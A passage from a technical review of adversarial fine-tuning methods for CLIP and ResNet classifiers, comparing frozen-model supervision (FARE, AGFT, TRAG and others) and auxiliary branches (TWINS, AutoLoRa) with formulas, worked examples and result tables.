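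where F is the Fisher information matrix. Near the start of training, L_general therefore acts like a weight penalty with sensitivities measured on the current attacked images. Li and colleagues kept only the diagonal of F, which treats the weights as independent, and estimated it on the original training data. CLIP's original data is not public, so its users would need a substitute.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with visual prompt tuning offer the clearest evidence against relying on weight distance alone. Prompt tuning leaves every weight of CLIP unchanged, so a weight penalty would have had no effect. Yet TeCoA with prompt tuning on TinyImageNet lowered mean clean accuracy from 60.0% to 28.5%, a much larger drop than with ordinary fine-tuning. PMG-AFT's additional loss terms raised clean accuracy to 36.0% and robust accuracy from 18.3% to 22.7%, but most of the loss in clean accuracy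 remained.

A weakness of constraining predictions is that L_general is computed only on the images and class prompts used in fine-tuning. On TinyImageNet, it compares the two models' probabilities for 200 classes of everyday objects and animals, so it doesn't directly constrain predictions for satellite images or tissue scans. Methods that act on the weights affect the model's behaviour on every kind of input, but they don't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't.

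## What the frozen model should supervise: predictions, features or attention

PMG-AFT gives the frozen model an attacked image and compares its class probabilities with the target model's. Other methods compare the two models' features (the embeddings from their image encoders) or which parts of an image each model matches to a text. Many of them also give the frozen model the clean image, so that the attack can't corrupt the reference.

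| Method | What the branch compares | Image given to the frozen model | Other supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | Class probabilities | Attacked | Class labels |
| FARE | Features | Clean | None |
| AGFT | Softened class probabilities | Clean | None |
| TGA-ZSR | Attention maps | Clean | Class labels |
| AdvFLYP with matching terms | Features and probabilities | Attacked | Web texts |
| TRAG | Features, weighted by direction | Clean | Class labels or captions |

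### Matching features without labels

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to correct two faults they saw in TeCoA. TeCoA trains against a fixed set of class prompts, so its loss doesn't measure how an image's embedding moves relative to any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so fine-tuning could make an embedding ten times longer without changing the loss. Vision-language models such as LLaVA use the embedding without normalizing its length, so they could receive inputs unlike any in their training.

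FARE's loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ is the target model's image encoder and φ₀ is the original one. PGD looks for the permitted image z that makes this distance largest, and training then reduces it.

This single term serves two purposes. The clean image is itself within the budget, so the loss is at least as large as the squared distance between the two models' embeddings of the clean image. If the loss is 0.04, the target model's embedding of the clean image is at most 0.2 from the original. The same holds for every attacked version, so an attack can move the target model's embedding by at most 0.4. (This assumes that PGD has found the true maximum.)

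The formal argument for matching features is a bound that holds for any text t:

$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\max(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2)}$$

If the embedding barely moves, the image's similarity to every class name barely changes. But the bound is a weak guarantee. In the earlier CLIP example, the similarities for "dog" and "cat" were 0.28 and 0.25. Each could move toward the other by the full bound, so "dog" is guaranteed to stay ahead only if the bound is below 0.015. An embedding of length 10 would then have to move less than 0.075, which is under 1% of its length.

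FARE's loss also does not encourage a greater distance between an image and the wrong classes. If the original CLIP places a picture only slightly closer to "dog" than to "wolf", a perfect copy of that embedding is still easy to push across the boundary. This may be why FARE kept more clean accuracy than any other method in Xing and colleagues' tests but had low robust accuracy.

QT-AFT keeps the feature target and also guides the fine-tuning with text. A generative model writes a detailed caption for each training image, and these captions replace short class names. Like FARE, QT-AFT aims to avoid overfitting to the training classes, but also to prepare the model for attacks computed against text.

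Confidence-aware weighting also penalises the distance from the frozen model's features, but on attacked images. It adds a KL term between the target model's clean and attacked predictions and gives this term more weight on images where the model's predictions are uncertain.

### Softened predictions in place of labels

Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, also dropped the labels but kept the class prompts. They object that a label treats all wrong classes alike, although a picture of a dog is closer to "wolf" than to "teapot". The frozen CLIP's probabilities for the clean image contain such relations, so AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) uses them as the training target:

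$$L=-\sum_j p_j\ln q_j,\qquad p_j\propto e^{\gamma\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t_j))/\tau},\qquad q_j\propto e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_j))/\tau}$$

Here p is the frozen model's distribution over the class prompts and q is the target model's. PGD raises this loss and the weight update lowers it. The researchers set γ to 0.4 and the temperature τ to 1/180, compared with CLIP's original 1/100.

The factor γ softens the targets. Cui and colleagues argue that CLIP's probabilities reflect both the relations between classes and a level of confidence, and that a robust model shouldn't have to match the confidence. The loss is lowest when p and q are equal, which happens when every gap between two similarities in the target model is γ times the corresponding gap in the frozen model. For example, if the frozen model's similarities are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22, its softened probabilities are 89%, 10% and 1%,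 and the target model can reproduce them with gaps of 0.012 instead of 0.03.

The published measurements fit this calculation closely. On clean images, the average gap between an image's highest and mean similarity to the candidate texts was 0.075 in the original CLIP and 0.029 in the AGFT model, a ratio of 0.39. Every adversarially fine-tuned model that Cui and colleagues measured was less confident than CLIP, which they take as support for softening. However, most of AGFT's drop comes from γ rather than from adversarial training itself. Mean confidence was 63.5% for CLIP, between 54% and 60% for the other three methods, and 23.7% for AGFT.

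Cui and colleagues also describe AGFT's aim as preserving each text's share of an image's total similarity. AGFT does worse than TeCoA by that standard. The highest similarity was about 1.35 times the mean in both CLIP and TeCoA, but 1.20 times the mean in AGFT. AGFT does better at preserving the ranking of classes. Cui and colleagues compared each model's five most probable classes with the original CLIP's five for the clean image, and divided the number of shared classes by the number of distinct classes in the two lists. Sharing four of the five classes gives an overlap of 67%, and sharing three gives 43%. The mean overlap on clean images was 62.5% for AGFT and 48.0% for TeCoA. On attacked images, it was 56.1% for AGFT and 43.0% for TeCoA.

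The ablation measures the effect of changing the target separately from the effect of the softening. The figures are means over ImageNet (the fine-tuning dataset) and 14 held-out datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD at 1/255.

| Training target | γ | 1/τ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (TeCoA) | n/a | 100 | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Frozen model's predictions | 1.0 | 100 | 61.0 | 45.1 |
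| Frozen model's predictions | 1.0 | 180 | 59.0 | 45.8 |
| Frozen model's predictions | 0.4 | 100 | 62.2 | 43.2 |
| Frozen model's predictions (AGFT) | 0.4 | 180 | 61.4 | 46.6 |
| Frozen model's predictions | 0.2 | 100 | 63.2 | 33.3 |

AGFT gained 8.1 points of robust accuracy over TeCoA, 6.6 of them from replacing labels with the frozen model's unchanged predictions. This replacement also accounts for nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy. Adjusting two settings added the other 1.5 points, and the researchers compared those settings on the same 15 datasets they used for their main results. With too much softening, at γ = 0.2 and CLIP's own temperature, robust accuracy was lower than TeCoA's.

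The size of the main effect is surprising because the frozen model is often wrong. The original CLIP classifies only 59.5% of clean ImageNet test images correctly. If its accuracy on the training images is similar, AGFT trains the target model to keep a wrong top prediction for about two images in five. The model so trained learned little about ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 60.1%, versus 63.5% for TeCoA. On most other datasets, the relations between classes evidently helped more than correct labels did.

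### Attention maps

TGA-ZSR supervises which parts of an image the model relies on. CLIP's transformer encoders divide an image into square patches and compute features for each one. TGA-ZSR compares these patch features with the text embedding of the correct class to map how strongly each patch matches the text. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the patches showing the dog should score highest, but an attack may shift the high scores to the grass.

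The method adds two distances between maps to the classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\|A_\theta(x+\delta)-A_0(x)\|+\beta\,\|A_\theta(x)-A_0(x)\|$$

where A_θ is the target model's map and A₀ is the frozen model's. The term weighted by α makes the map of the attacked image resemble the original map of the clean image, which should improve robustness. The term weighted by β keeps the clean map in place, which should protect clean accuracy.

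An attention map is a narrow summary of the features. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP divides a standard image into 49 patches, so the branch compares only 49 numbers, each of which depends on how a patch relates to the correct class's text. If an attack makes a patch look more like a wrong class but no less like the right one, the map doesn't change. The penalty therefore leaves much of the representation unconstrained. As Cui and colleagues note, it also requires patch-level attention maps, so it doesn't apply to CLIP versions built on ResNets.

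### Matching both features and predictions

Xing and colleagues tested feature and prediction matching separately and together, as additions to AdvFLYP. For a batch of N images, the two penalties are

$$L_{\text{feat}}=\frac1N\Big[\|X_{\text{adv}}-X_{\text{ori-adv}}\|_F+\|X_{\text{adv}}-X_{\text{clean}}\|_F\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{logit}}=\frac1N\Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ori-adv}})+\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})\Big]$$

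X contains the image embeddings, scaled to length 1, and P contains the images' probabilities over the texts in the batch. The subscripts mean the same as in PMG-AFT, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In each penalty, only the part with X_ori-adv or P_ori-adv involves the frozen model. The rest compares the target model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

The researchers added the same penalties to TeCoA. The table gives means over 14 held-out datasets, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

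| Penalty | AdvFLYP, robust (%) | AdvFLYP, clean (%) | TeCoA, robust (%) | TeCoA, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.94 | 54.27 | 32.17 | 51.35 |
| Predictions | 37.40 | 53.86 | 33.89 | 54.25 |
| Features | 35.01 | 57.50 | 32.94 | 52.31 |
| Both | 37.74 | 55.84 | 33.88 | 54.22 |

The effects of matching the frozen model's features or predictions differed across three experiments. With AdvFLYP, matching features raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness almost unchanged, while matching predictions raised robustness by 2.5 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. With TeCoA, matching predictions improved both measures more than matching features did. Wang and colleagues had found feature matching harmful in PMG-AFT.

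Xing and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that TeCoA trains a classifier, for which the logits matter most. The second is that AdvFLYP attacks noisy web images through a contrastive loss, which may distort their embeddings more and so leave more for a feature penalty to correct. Across 256 ImageNet pictures, the angle between clean and attacked embeddings averaged 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 6.8 degrees after AdvFLYP and 5.6 degrees after AdvFLYP with both penalties. The penalties therefore bring clean and attacked embeddings closer together, but these measurements don't compare the two training attacks, so they aren't evidence that AdvFLYP's attack distorts embeddings more than TeCoA's.

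A simpler possibility is that the penalties had different strengths. Xing and colleagues gave every term a weight of 1 without further tuning. Equal weights don't make a distance and a KL divergence equally strong. The intended strength of the feature penalty is also unclear. The printed formula divides the norm of the whole batch by the batch size N, while the paper's pseudocode appears to average the individual images' distances. If all 256 images in a batch have drifted equally far, the average is 16 times larger than the value from the formula.

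The frozen model accounts for only part of the benefit. In a smaller test with 100,000 web pairs, Xing and colleagues removed the parts that compare the target model with itself and concluded that these parts also matter, especially for clean accuracy.

### Which directions each penalty constrains

A geometric analysis in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* gives a more principled comparison. Three of the four researchers behind AGFT published it, together with a method called TRAG. They scale all embeddings to length 1 and define an image's drift as

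$$\Delta r=r_\theta(x+\delta)-r_0(x)$$

where r₀(x) is the frozen model's embedding of the clean image and r_θ(x+δ) is the target model's embedding of the attacked one. If s_i and s_j are the embeddings of two candidate texts, the drift changes the image's preference for text i over text j by (s_i − s_j)·Δr. Only the part of the drift that lies along the difference between the two texts affects the choice between them.

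Feature matching penalises the squared length of the drift, whatever its direction. For prediction matching, the researchers approximate the KL divergence from the frozen model's probabilities p to the target model's when the drift is small:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta r^{\top}H_0\,\Delta r,\qquad H_0=\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_i\,p_j\,(s_i-s_j)(s_i-s_j)^{\top}$$

Each pair of texts adds a penalty along the line between them, weighted by the product of their two probabilities.

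A two-dimensional case shows the difference. Let the texts be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, and ignore the requirement that the image embedding has length 1. The double sum counts the pair twice, so

$$H_0=\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 0.09\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&-0.09\\-0.09&0.09\end{pmatrix}$$

| Drift of length d | Feature matching | Prediction matching |
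|---|---|---|
| Along (1, −1), towards one text and away from the other | d² | 0.09d² |
| Along (1, 1), equally towards both texts | d² | 0 |

For d = 0.2 along (1, −1), the approximation gives 0.0036 and the exact divergence is 0.0033.

Drift along (1, 1) doesn't affect the choice between these two texts, but it could affect a class that wasn't among the fine-tuning prompts. If a user later adds a class with the text embedding (0, −1), the same drift moves the image away from that class and towards both of the others. Prediction matching can't prevent this because it only penalizes drift along the differences between the candidate texts. With C texts, these differences span at most C − 1 dimensions, so the 200 classes of TinyImageNet leave more than 300 of the 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32's embedding space unpenalized for a given image.

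When predictions are confident, the penalty protects even fewer of the differences between classes. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight of the pair falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. This is a clearer reason for softening than the argument about confidence. In the example with "dog", "cat" and "horse", AGFT's softened targets double the weight of the pair "dog" and "cat" and raise that of "cat" and "horse" about elevenfold, so the penalty covers more of these differences.

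The analysis fits AGFT, whose frozen model receives the clean image, better than it fits PMG-AFT or FARE. PMG-AFT takes its reference from the attacked image, so the reference changes with the attack. It also reverses the order of the KL divergence, but this makes no difference for small drifts. For FARE, the analysis scales embeddings to length 1 and so leaves out the changes in length that FARE tries to prevent. Real drifts are also not small, and CLIP's temperature multiplies changes in similarity by 100, so the approximation shows which directions a penalty covers more reliably than how strong the penalty is.

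### A penalty built from the text encoder

TRAG aims for a penalty that covers many directions but is strongest in those along which meanings differ. Since the class names users will enter later are unknown, it estimates these directions from the frozen text encoder. It starts from a set of anchor texts, by default the 1,000 ImageNet class names. For each anchor, it calculates how small changes to the anchor's input word embeddings would affect the text embedding. Some changes barely move the text embedding, while others move it far, mostly in certain directions.

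These responses determine how to divide a fixed total penalty among the directions. For each small change in the text, the TRAG paper considers the most damaging permitted drift, the one that most alters how much better the image matches the original text than the changed text. It then chooses the penalties that minimise the average damage over many such changes. If k_i is the mean squared response in direction i and q_i is the penalty there, this means minimising the sum of k_i/q_i, which makes q_i proportional to the square root of k_i.

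For example, take two directions with mean squared responses of 16 and 1 and a total penalty of 2:

| Rule for dividing the penalty | Penalties | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| Proportional to the squared response | 1.88 and 0.12 | 8.5 + 8.5 = 17 |
| Proportional to its square root (TRAG) | 1.6 and 0.4 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 |

Ignoring the responses and following them too closely are equally bad here. The square-root rule favours the sensitive direction but still protects the other.

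This calculation gives each anchor j a matrix of penalties W_j. For a training image, TRAG averages the matrices using weights π_j(x), the frozen CLIP's probabilities for the clean image over the anchors. A picture of a dog therefore gets a penalty based mainly on "dog" and similar class names. After rescaling the average to a fixed total, which gives the matrix M_x, the method adds it to the task loss:

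$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r$$

The task loss is TeCoA's for labelled images and a contrastive loss for image-text pairs. In the experiments on labelled images, λ is 15. PGD maximises the whole sum, so it searches for images that the target model misclassifies and for images whose embeddings drift in the penalised directions.

TRAG's weakest step is using small changes in the encoder's input to stand in for changes in meaning. It treats every direction in that input space as equally likely, but a small step away from the representation of "dog" does not usually lead to another word. The researchers do offer a check that needs no training, comparing each method's penalty matrix with the directions in which the class names of the test datasets vary. TRAG's matrix was closer to these directions than the matrix for either feature or prediction matching, and generally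 closer than the best fixed mixture of the two.

The exact choice of anchors seems to matter little. TRAG had higher mean clean and robust accuracy than the published methods it was compared with, even when its only anchors were the ten CIFAR-10 class names. Clean accuracy rose with larger anchor sets, up to the names in ImageNet-21K, but robust accuracy was highest with the usual 1,000 anchors.

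### Comparing the penalties under one recipe

Published methods differ in optimiser, number of epochs and attack as well as in penalty. The TRAG paper removes the other differences by testing several penalties in the same training pipeline, with ViT-B/32, ImageNet and a budget of 2/255. "Uniform" uses the same average matrix for every image, and "shuffled" assigns the anchors' matrices to the wrong anchors. Accuracies are means over ImageNet and 15 held-out datasets, under two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

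| Penalty | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.69 | 34.44 |
| Prediction matching | 54.81 | 34.91 |
| Both | 58.72 | 34.44 |
| TRAG, uniform | 58.92 | 34.66 |
| TRAG, shuffled | 58.83 | 34.76 |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 |

The robust accuracies differ by at most 0.7 points. In the same paper's tests of published methods, each with its own recipe, FARE reached 29.3%, PMG-AFT 32.0% and AGFT 33.6%. Plain feature matching in the common pipeline beat all three on both clean and robust accuracy. FARE and this version of feature matching both use features as the target, so the five-point gap between them must come from the rest of the training, such as the task loss or the optimiser.

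The choice of penalty affected clean accuracy more, with feature matching 3.9 points ahead of prediction matching. This agrees with the AdvFLYP results, where matching features helped clean accuracy and matching predictions helped robustness. These results still disagree with PMG-AFT and with Xing and colleagues' version of TeCoA, though differences in penalty strength could explain why.

TRAG led feature matching by a modest 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 points of robust accuracy. Attaching the matrices to the wrong anchors lowered TRAG's clean and robust accuracy by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, so most of its performance doesn't depend on the link between a text and its responses. The table gives one figure for each setting and no spread between runs, which makes the smallest differences hard to interpret. It also has no row for the pipeline without a frozen model, so readers can compare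 kinds of supervision but can't tell how much the supervision itself contributes.

### How much of the original model survives

The TRAG paper also measured what each method preserved, using 500 images from each of 15 held-out datasets. Feature distance is the mean squared distance from the original embedding of the clean image, with embeddings scaled to length 1. Relation error is the KL divergence from the original CLIP's clean predictions over the test dataset's classes. Retention is the share of the original CLIP's correct clean predictions that the fine-tuned model still makes under attack.

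| Method | Retention (%) | Feature distance, clean | Feature distance, attacked | Relation error, clean | Relation error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 44.56 | 0.179 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 1.127 |
| Prediction matching | 45.49 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.632 | 1.073 |
| Both | 45.01 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.486 | 1.091 |
| TRAG | 46.26 | 0.242 | 0.271 | 0.453 | 0.995 |
| AGFT | 44.97 | 0.599 | 0.613 | 1.167 | 1.500 |
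| PMG-AFT | 42.58 | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.662 | 1.183 |
| QT-AFT | 40.47 | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.449 | 1.119 |
| FARE | 39.70 | 0.161 | 0.194 | 0.433 | 1.187 |
| TGA-ZSR | 36.73 | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.886 | 1.592 |
| TeCoA | 34.50 | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.866 | 1.503 |

The first four rows come from the common pipeline, so they allow the fairest comparison. On clean images, feature matching kept the predictions for new classes closer to the original than prediction matching did, even though prediction matching trains on predictions directly. This is expected from the directional analysis, because prediction matching protects only the differences between the fine-tuning classes. On attacked images, the order reversed. TRAG allowed more drift than feature matching but had a lower relation error on both clean and attacked images, which supports the idea that the direction of the drift matters as well as its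 length.

Small drift alone did not make a model robust. FARE stayed closest to the original features but retained fewer correct predictions under attack than AGFT, which drifted much further. Even FARE's drift was far too large for the bound on cosine similarity to guarantee anything. Its squared distance of 0.161 on clean images corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.4, roughly 50 times what the bound allows in the "dog" and "cat" example.

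TGA-ZSR drifted further than TeCoA, which has no frozen model at all. Keeping the attention maps similar evidently didn't keep the embeddings similar.

AGFT's relation errors overstate how much it changed, because the measure counts lower confidence as an error. In the example with three animals, shrinking all the gaps to 40% of their size doesn't change the ranking but produces a relation error of 0.19.

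### Training time and memory

The TRAG paper also compares the computing resources each method needs to fine-tune ViT-B/32 on ImageNet using two RTX 3090 graphics cards. Each method uses its own training settings, and the memory figures are peak use per card.

| Method | Total hours | Epochs | Minutes per epoch | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 3.02 | 2 | 90.58 | 6.01 |
| QT-AFT | 3.32 | 2 | 99.68 | 6.01 |
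| TeCoA | 4.08 | 10 | 24.49 | 4.80 |
| TRAG | 4.11 | 5 | 49.28 | 7.32 |
| AGFT | 4.57 | 10 | 27.44 | 5.44 |
| PMG-AFT | 6.15 | 10 | 36.93 | 8.00 |
| TGA-ZSR | 7.43 | 10 | 44.59 | 8.17 |

Running the frozen model adds little time or memory. AGFT adds one forward pass through it to each of TeCoA's updates, which lengthened an epoch by 12% and took an extra 0.64 GiB of memory. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR add more overhead because they also run the target model on clean images.

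The number of attack steps has a much larger effect. TeCoA normally uses two PGD steps, TRAG five and FARE ten. Counting the weight update, that makes 3, 6 and 11 passes, so an epoch of TRAG should take about twice as long as one of TeCoA, and an epoch of FARE 3.7 times as long. The measured times match these ratios almost exactly. FARE still finished first because it trained for only two epochs.

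All the times exclude preparation. For TRAG, calculating the penalties for 1,000 anchors took 6.25 minutes and was done only once. QT-AFT needs a caption for every training image, so on ImageNet a generative model has to caption more than 1.2 million images before fine-tuning can begin.

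## Auxiliary branches that are trained along with the model

Researchers can also train an auxiliary branch during fine-tuning, usually to separate the objectives for clean and attacked images, which could otherwise pull the same weights in different directions. Most research on such branches concerns ordinary image classifiers rather than CLIP. Researchers take a network pre-trained on ImageNet, often adversarially, and give it a new classification layer. They then adversarially fine-tune it on a labelled downstream dataset, such as photographs of 200 bird species, and test it on test images from the same dataset.

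These tests don't measure zero-shot transfer, because a network with one output for each bird species can't classify anything else. The tests can reveal robust overfitting, but not the dataset gap or the loss of prior ability.

### TWINS and the statistics of pre-training

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature by subtracting its mean over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. The layer also keeps running averages of these statistics, which it uses on test images.

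Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, start from a ResNet-50 with adversarial pre-training on ImageNet and send attacked images through it along two paths. Both paths use the same weights. The adaptive path normalises with the statistics of the current batch, and the frozen path always uses those saved from pre-training. Each path receives half of the batch:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{B/2}\ell\big(h_{\text{adaptive}}(\tilde x_j),y_j\big)+\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B}\ell\big(h_{\text{frozen}}(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)$$

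Here B is the batch size, ℓ the cross-entropy and x̃ an image that PGD has perturbed against the adaptive path. Only the adaptive path remains after training. Splitting the batch keeps the extra computation negligible. In this form, TWINS doesn't separate clean images from attacked ones, but its second path became the template for later methods that do.

Liu and colleagues first tried matching features with a frozen copy of the robust network. On CIFAR-10, this improved neither clean nor robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, it slightly raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. They suggest that the penalty for mismatched features was too strong. However, they searched over penalty weights as small as 0.00001 and chose a larger one for each dataset, so the penalty's strength alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

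The frozen path also changes the gradients. If all the weights feeding a standard batch-normalisation layer double, the layer divides by twice the standard deviation, so its output stays the same but the gradient halves. The gradient's length therefore depends on the size of the weights as well as the steepness of the loss. Fixed statistics remove this dependence on weight size. In the experiments, TWINS had larger gradients than plain adversarial fine-tuning, mostly with smaller relative variation.

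The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, at its best during training and after the last epoch.

| Dataset | Plain, best (%) | Plain, final (%) | TWINS, best (%) | TWINS, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.84 | 49.41 | 53.23 | 52.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.38 | 28.52 | 31.60 | 31.08 |
| Caltech-256 | 49.09 | 48.37 | 48.80 | 48.40 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 27.08 | 26.60 | 29.24 | 29.24 |
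| Stanford Dogs | 21.19 | 19.80 | 20.89 | 20.58 |

With TWINS, the mean drop from the best checkpoint to the final one shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4, which is direct evidence that it reduced robust overfitting. TWINS finished 1.8 points ahead on average, but only 0.6 points of that came from a higher peak. Early stopping could have recovered most of the rest without a second path. On the three datasets where Liu and colleagues tracked the weights, TWINS also moved away from the pre-trained weights faster than plain fine-tuning did, which counts against the idea that moving further from them always means more overfitting.

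TWINS improves average accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.5 points, calculated from the three-run means in the paper's supplement, though it is behind on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain of 1.21 points, based on the more robust of two runs for each method. The 2.7-point gain in clean accuracy is more reliable.

Replacing the saved statistics with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but TWINS still beat plain fine-tuning on some datasets. Some of its benefit therefore comes from information kept from pre-training and some from the altered gradients.

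### Conflicting gradients

Adversarial fine-tuning often uses a TRADES-style loss, with a classification term for clean images and a KL term for attacked ones. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, argue that these two terms interfere with each other. For each training image, they calculated the gradient of each term with respect to the feature extractor (the whole network before its classification layer). They took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

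The average similarity was very low under plain fine-tuning on the three datasets plotted. TWINS had a higher average similarity and was also more robust.

In a hypothetical network with two weights, the clean gradient is (5, 1) and the adversarial gradient is (−5, 1). Their cosine similarity is −24/26, or about −0.92. The table shows the effect of one step at a learning rate of 0.1 if both losses are treated as locally linear.

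| Gradient used | Change in weights | Change in clean loss | Change in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (−0.5, −0.1) | −2.6 | +2.4 |
| Adversarial | (0.5, −0.1) | +2.4 | −2.6 |
| Sum of both | (0, −0.2) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Adding the gradients cancels nearly all of both, and the small remainder is unstable. If the adversarial gradient is 20% longer in one batch, the sum is (−1, 2.2). If it is 20% shorter in the next, the sum is (1, 1.8). The first weight then moves back and forth without making progress.

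But the example also shows that the clean and adversarial objectives conflict. Following only the adversarial gradient lowers the adversarial loss 13 times as fast and raises the clean loss almost as quickly. A method that doesn't update the main network with the clean gradient therefore needs another way to preserve clean accuracy.

Low similarity doesn't always mean that two gradients conflict, either. When they are perpendicular, a small step along one leaves the other loss unchanged, and they don't cancel. Xu and colleagues treat perpendicular and opposed gradients as the same problem, although only opposed gradients behave as in the example. The link they report between similarity and robustness is also a correlation across methods that differ in other ways.

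### AutoLoRa's low-rank branch

AutoLoRa sends attacked images through the main network and clean images through a modified version of it. The modified version replaces the feature extractor's weights W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. The product BA has the same shape as W but far fewer trainable parameters. For example, a 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but a product of rank 8 needs only 2 × 512 × 8, or 8,192, parameters. B starts at zero, so the two versions are identical at first.

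The loss for one image has three terms:

$$L=-\lambda_1\ln P_{\text{branch}}(y)-(1-\lambda_1)\ln P_{\text{adv}}(y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{branch}})$$

P_branch is the prediction for the clean image under W + BA, and P_adv is the main network's prediction for the attacked image. Training treats W as a constant when calculating P_branch, so the clean classification loss can change A and B but not the feature extractor. Clean images influence the extractor only through the KL term, which uses the branch's predictions as soft targets.

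The separation is incomplete. Both versions share the final classification layer, which the clean and adversarial losses both update. In the algorithm as printed, the KL term also changes A and B, pulling the branch towards the main network's predictions. The branch also changes whenever W does, because it is W plus a small correction.

AutoLoRa sets the loss weights from the branch's accuracy s on clean training images:

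$$\lambda_1=1-s,\qquad \lambda_2=6s$$

As accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, the weights of the three terms change from 0.7, 0.3 and 1.8 to 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. The branch therefore learns the task first, and its predictions are given more weight as they improve.

AutoLoRa starts with a learning rate of 0.01. It sets aside 5% of the training images, monitors robust accuracy on them, and halves the rate when progress stalls. It then returns to the best weights found so far, which is close to early stopping. TWINS needed a separate search for its settings on every dataset, so AutoLoRa's automatic schedules are a practical advantage.

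After training, the user discards A and B, and the main network runs at its normal speed. During training, the branch adds 4.87% more parameters at the standard rank of 8, 1.30% at rank 2, and 9.62% at rank 16. Ranks above 8 brought no consistent gain.

### Results on six downstream datasets

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, both adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy for the ResNet-50 at 8/255. "Plain" is fine-tuning with the TRADES-like loss, which TWINS also uses here.

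| Dataset | PGD-10, plain (%) | PGD-10, TWINS (%) | PGD-10, AutoLoRa (%) | AutoAttack, plain (%) | AutoAttack, TWINS (%) | AutoAttack, AutoLoRa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.51 | 56.77 | 57.16 | 51.67 | 51.73 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.25 | 33.79 | 35.25 | 28.26 | 28.37 | 29.50 |
| DTD-57 (textures) | 27.36 | 28.94 | 30.21 | 23.35 | 23.88 | 25.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.87 | 24.98 | 25.32 | 12.73 | 14.41 | 17.44 |
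| CUB-200 | 28.37 | 29.60 | 31.07 | 23.09 | 23.71 | 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 | 47.76 | 47.79 | 47.82 | 42.17 | 42.27 | 42.63 |
| Mean | 36.35 | 36.98 | 37.81 | 30.21 | 30.73 | 31.93 |

AutoLoRa had the highest robust accuracy on every dataset, but its average lead over TWINS under AutoAttack was only 1.2 points. Mean clean accuracy was 64.9% for plain fine-tuning, 67.1% for TWINS and 66.9% for AutoLoRa. The ResNet-18 results are similar, with AutoLoRa 1.2 points ahead of TWINS under AutoAttack and 0.7 points behind on clean images. AutoLoRa improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain fine-tuning.

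Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and report that all the gains in robust accuracy are statistically significant. These tests deserve some caution, because one of the gains reported as significant (p = 0.04) is a lead over TWINS of only 0.03 points under PGD-10 on Caltech-256. That is one image out of 3,549, so repeated runs would have to agree almost perfectly for the difference to be significant. Across three runs by Liu and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy on their split of the same dataset had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points.

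It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the separation. AutoLoRa adds a classification loss on attacked images, which the plain method lacks, and changes the loss weights during training. There is no control run with the same loss terms and schedules but without the branch. Xu and colleagues applied the automatic learning rate to TWINS, and its robust accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, so the learning-rate schedule probably doesn't explain the gain.

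### Separating features instead of gradients

*Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacked image's features mix useful information with a part that the attack has corrupted. Its method, adversarial fine-tuning via disentanglement (AFD), adds two linear layers, D₁ and D₂, between the feature extractor and the classifier to separate them. D₁ should produce the useful features f₁, and D₂ the corrupted features f₂.

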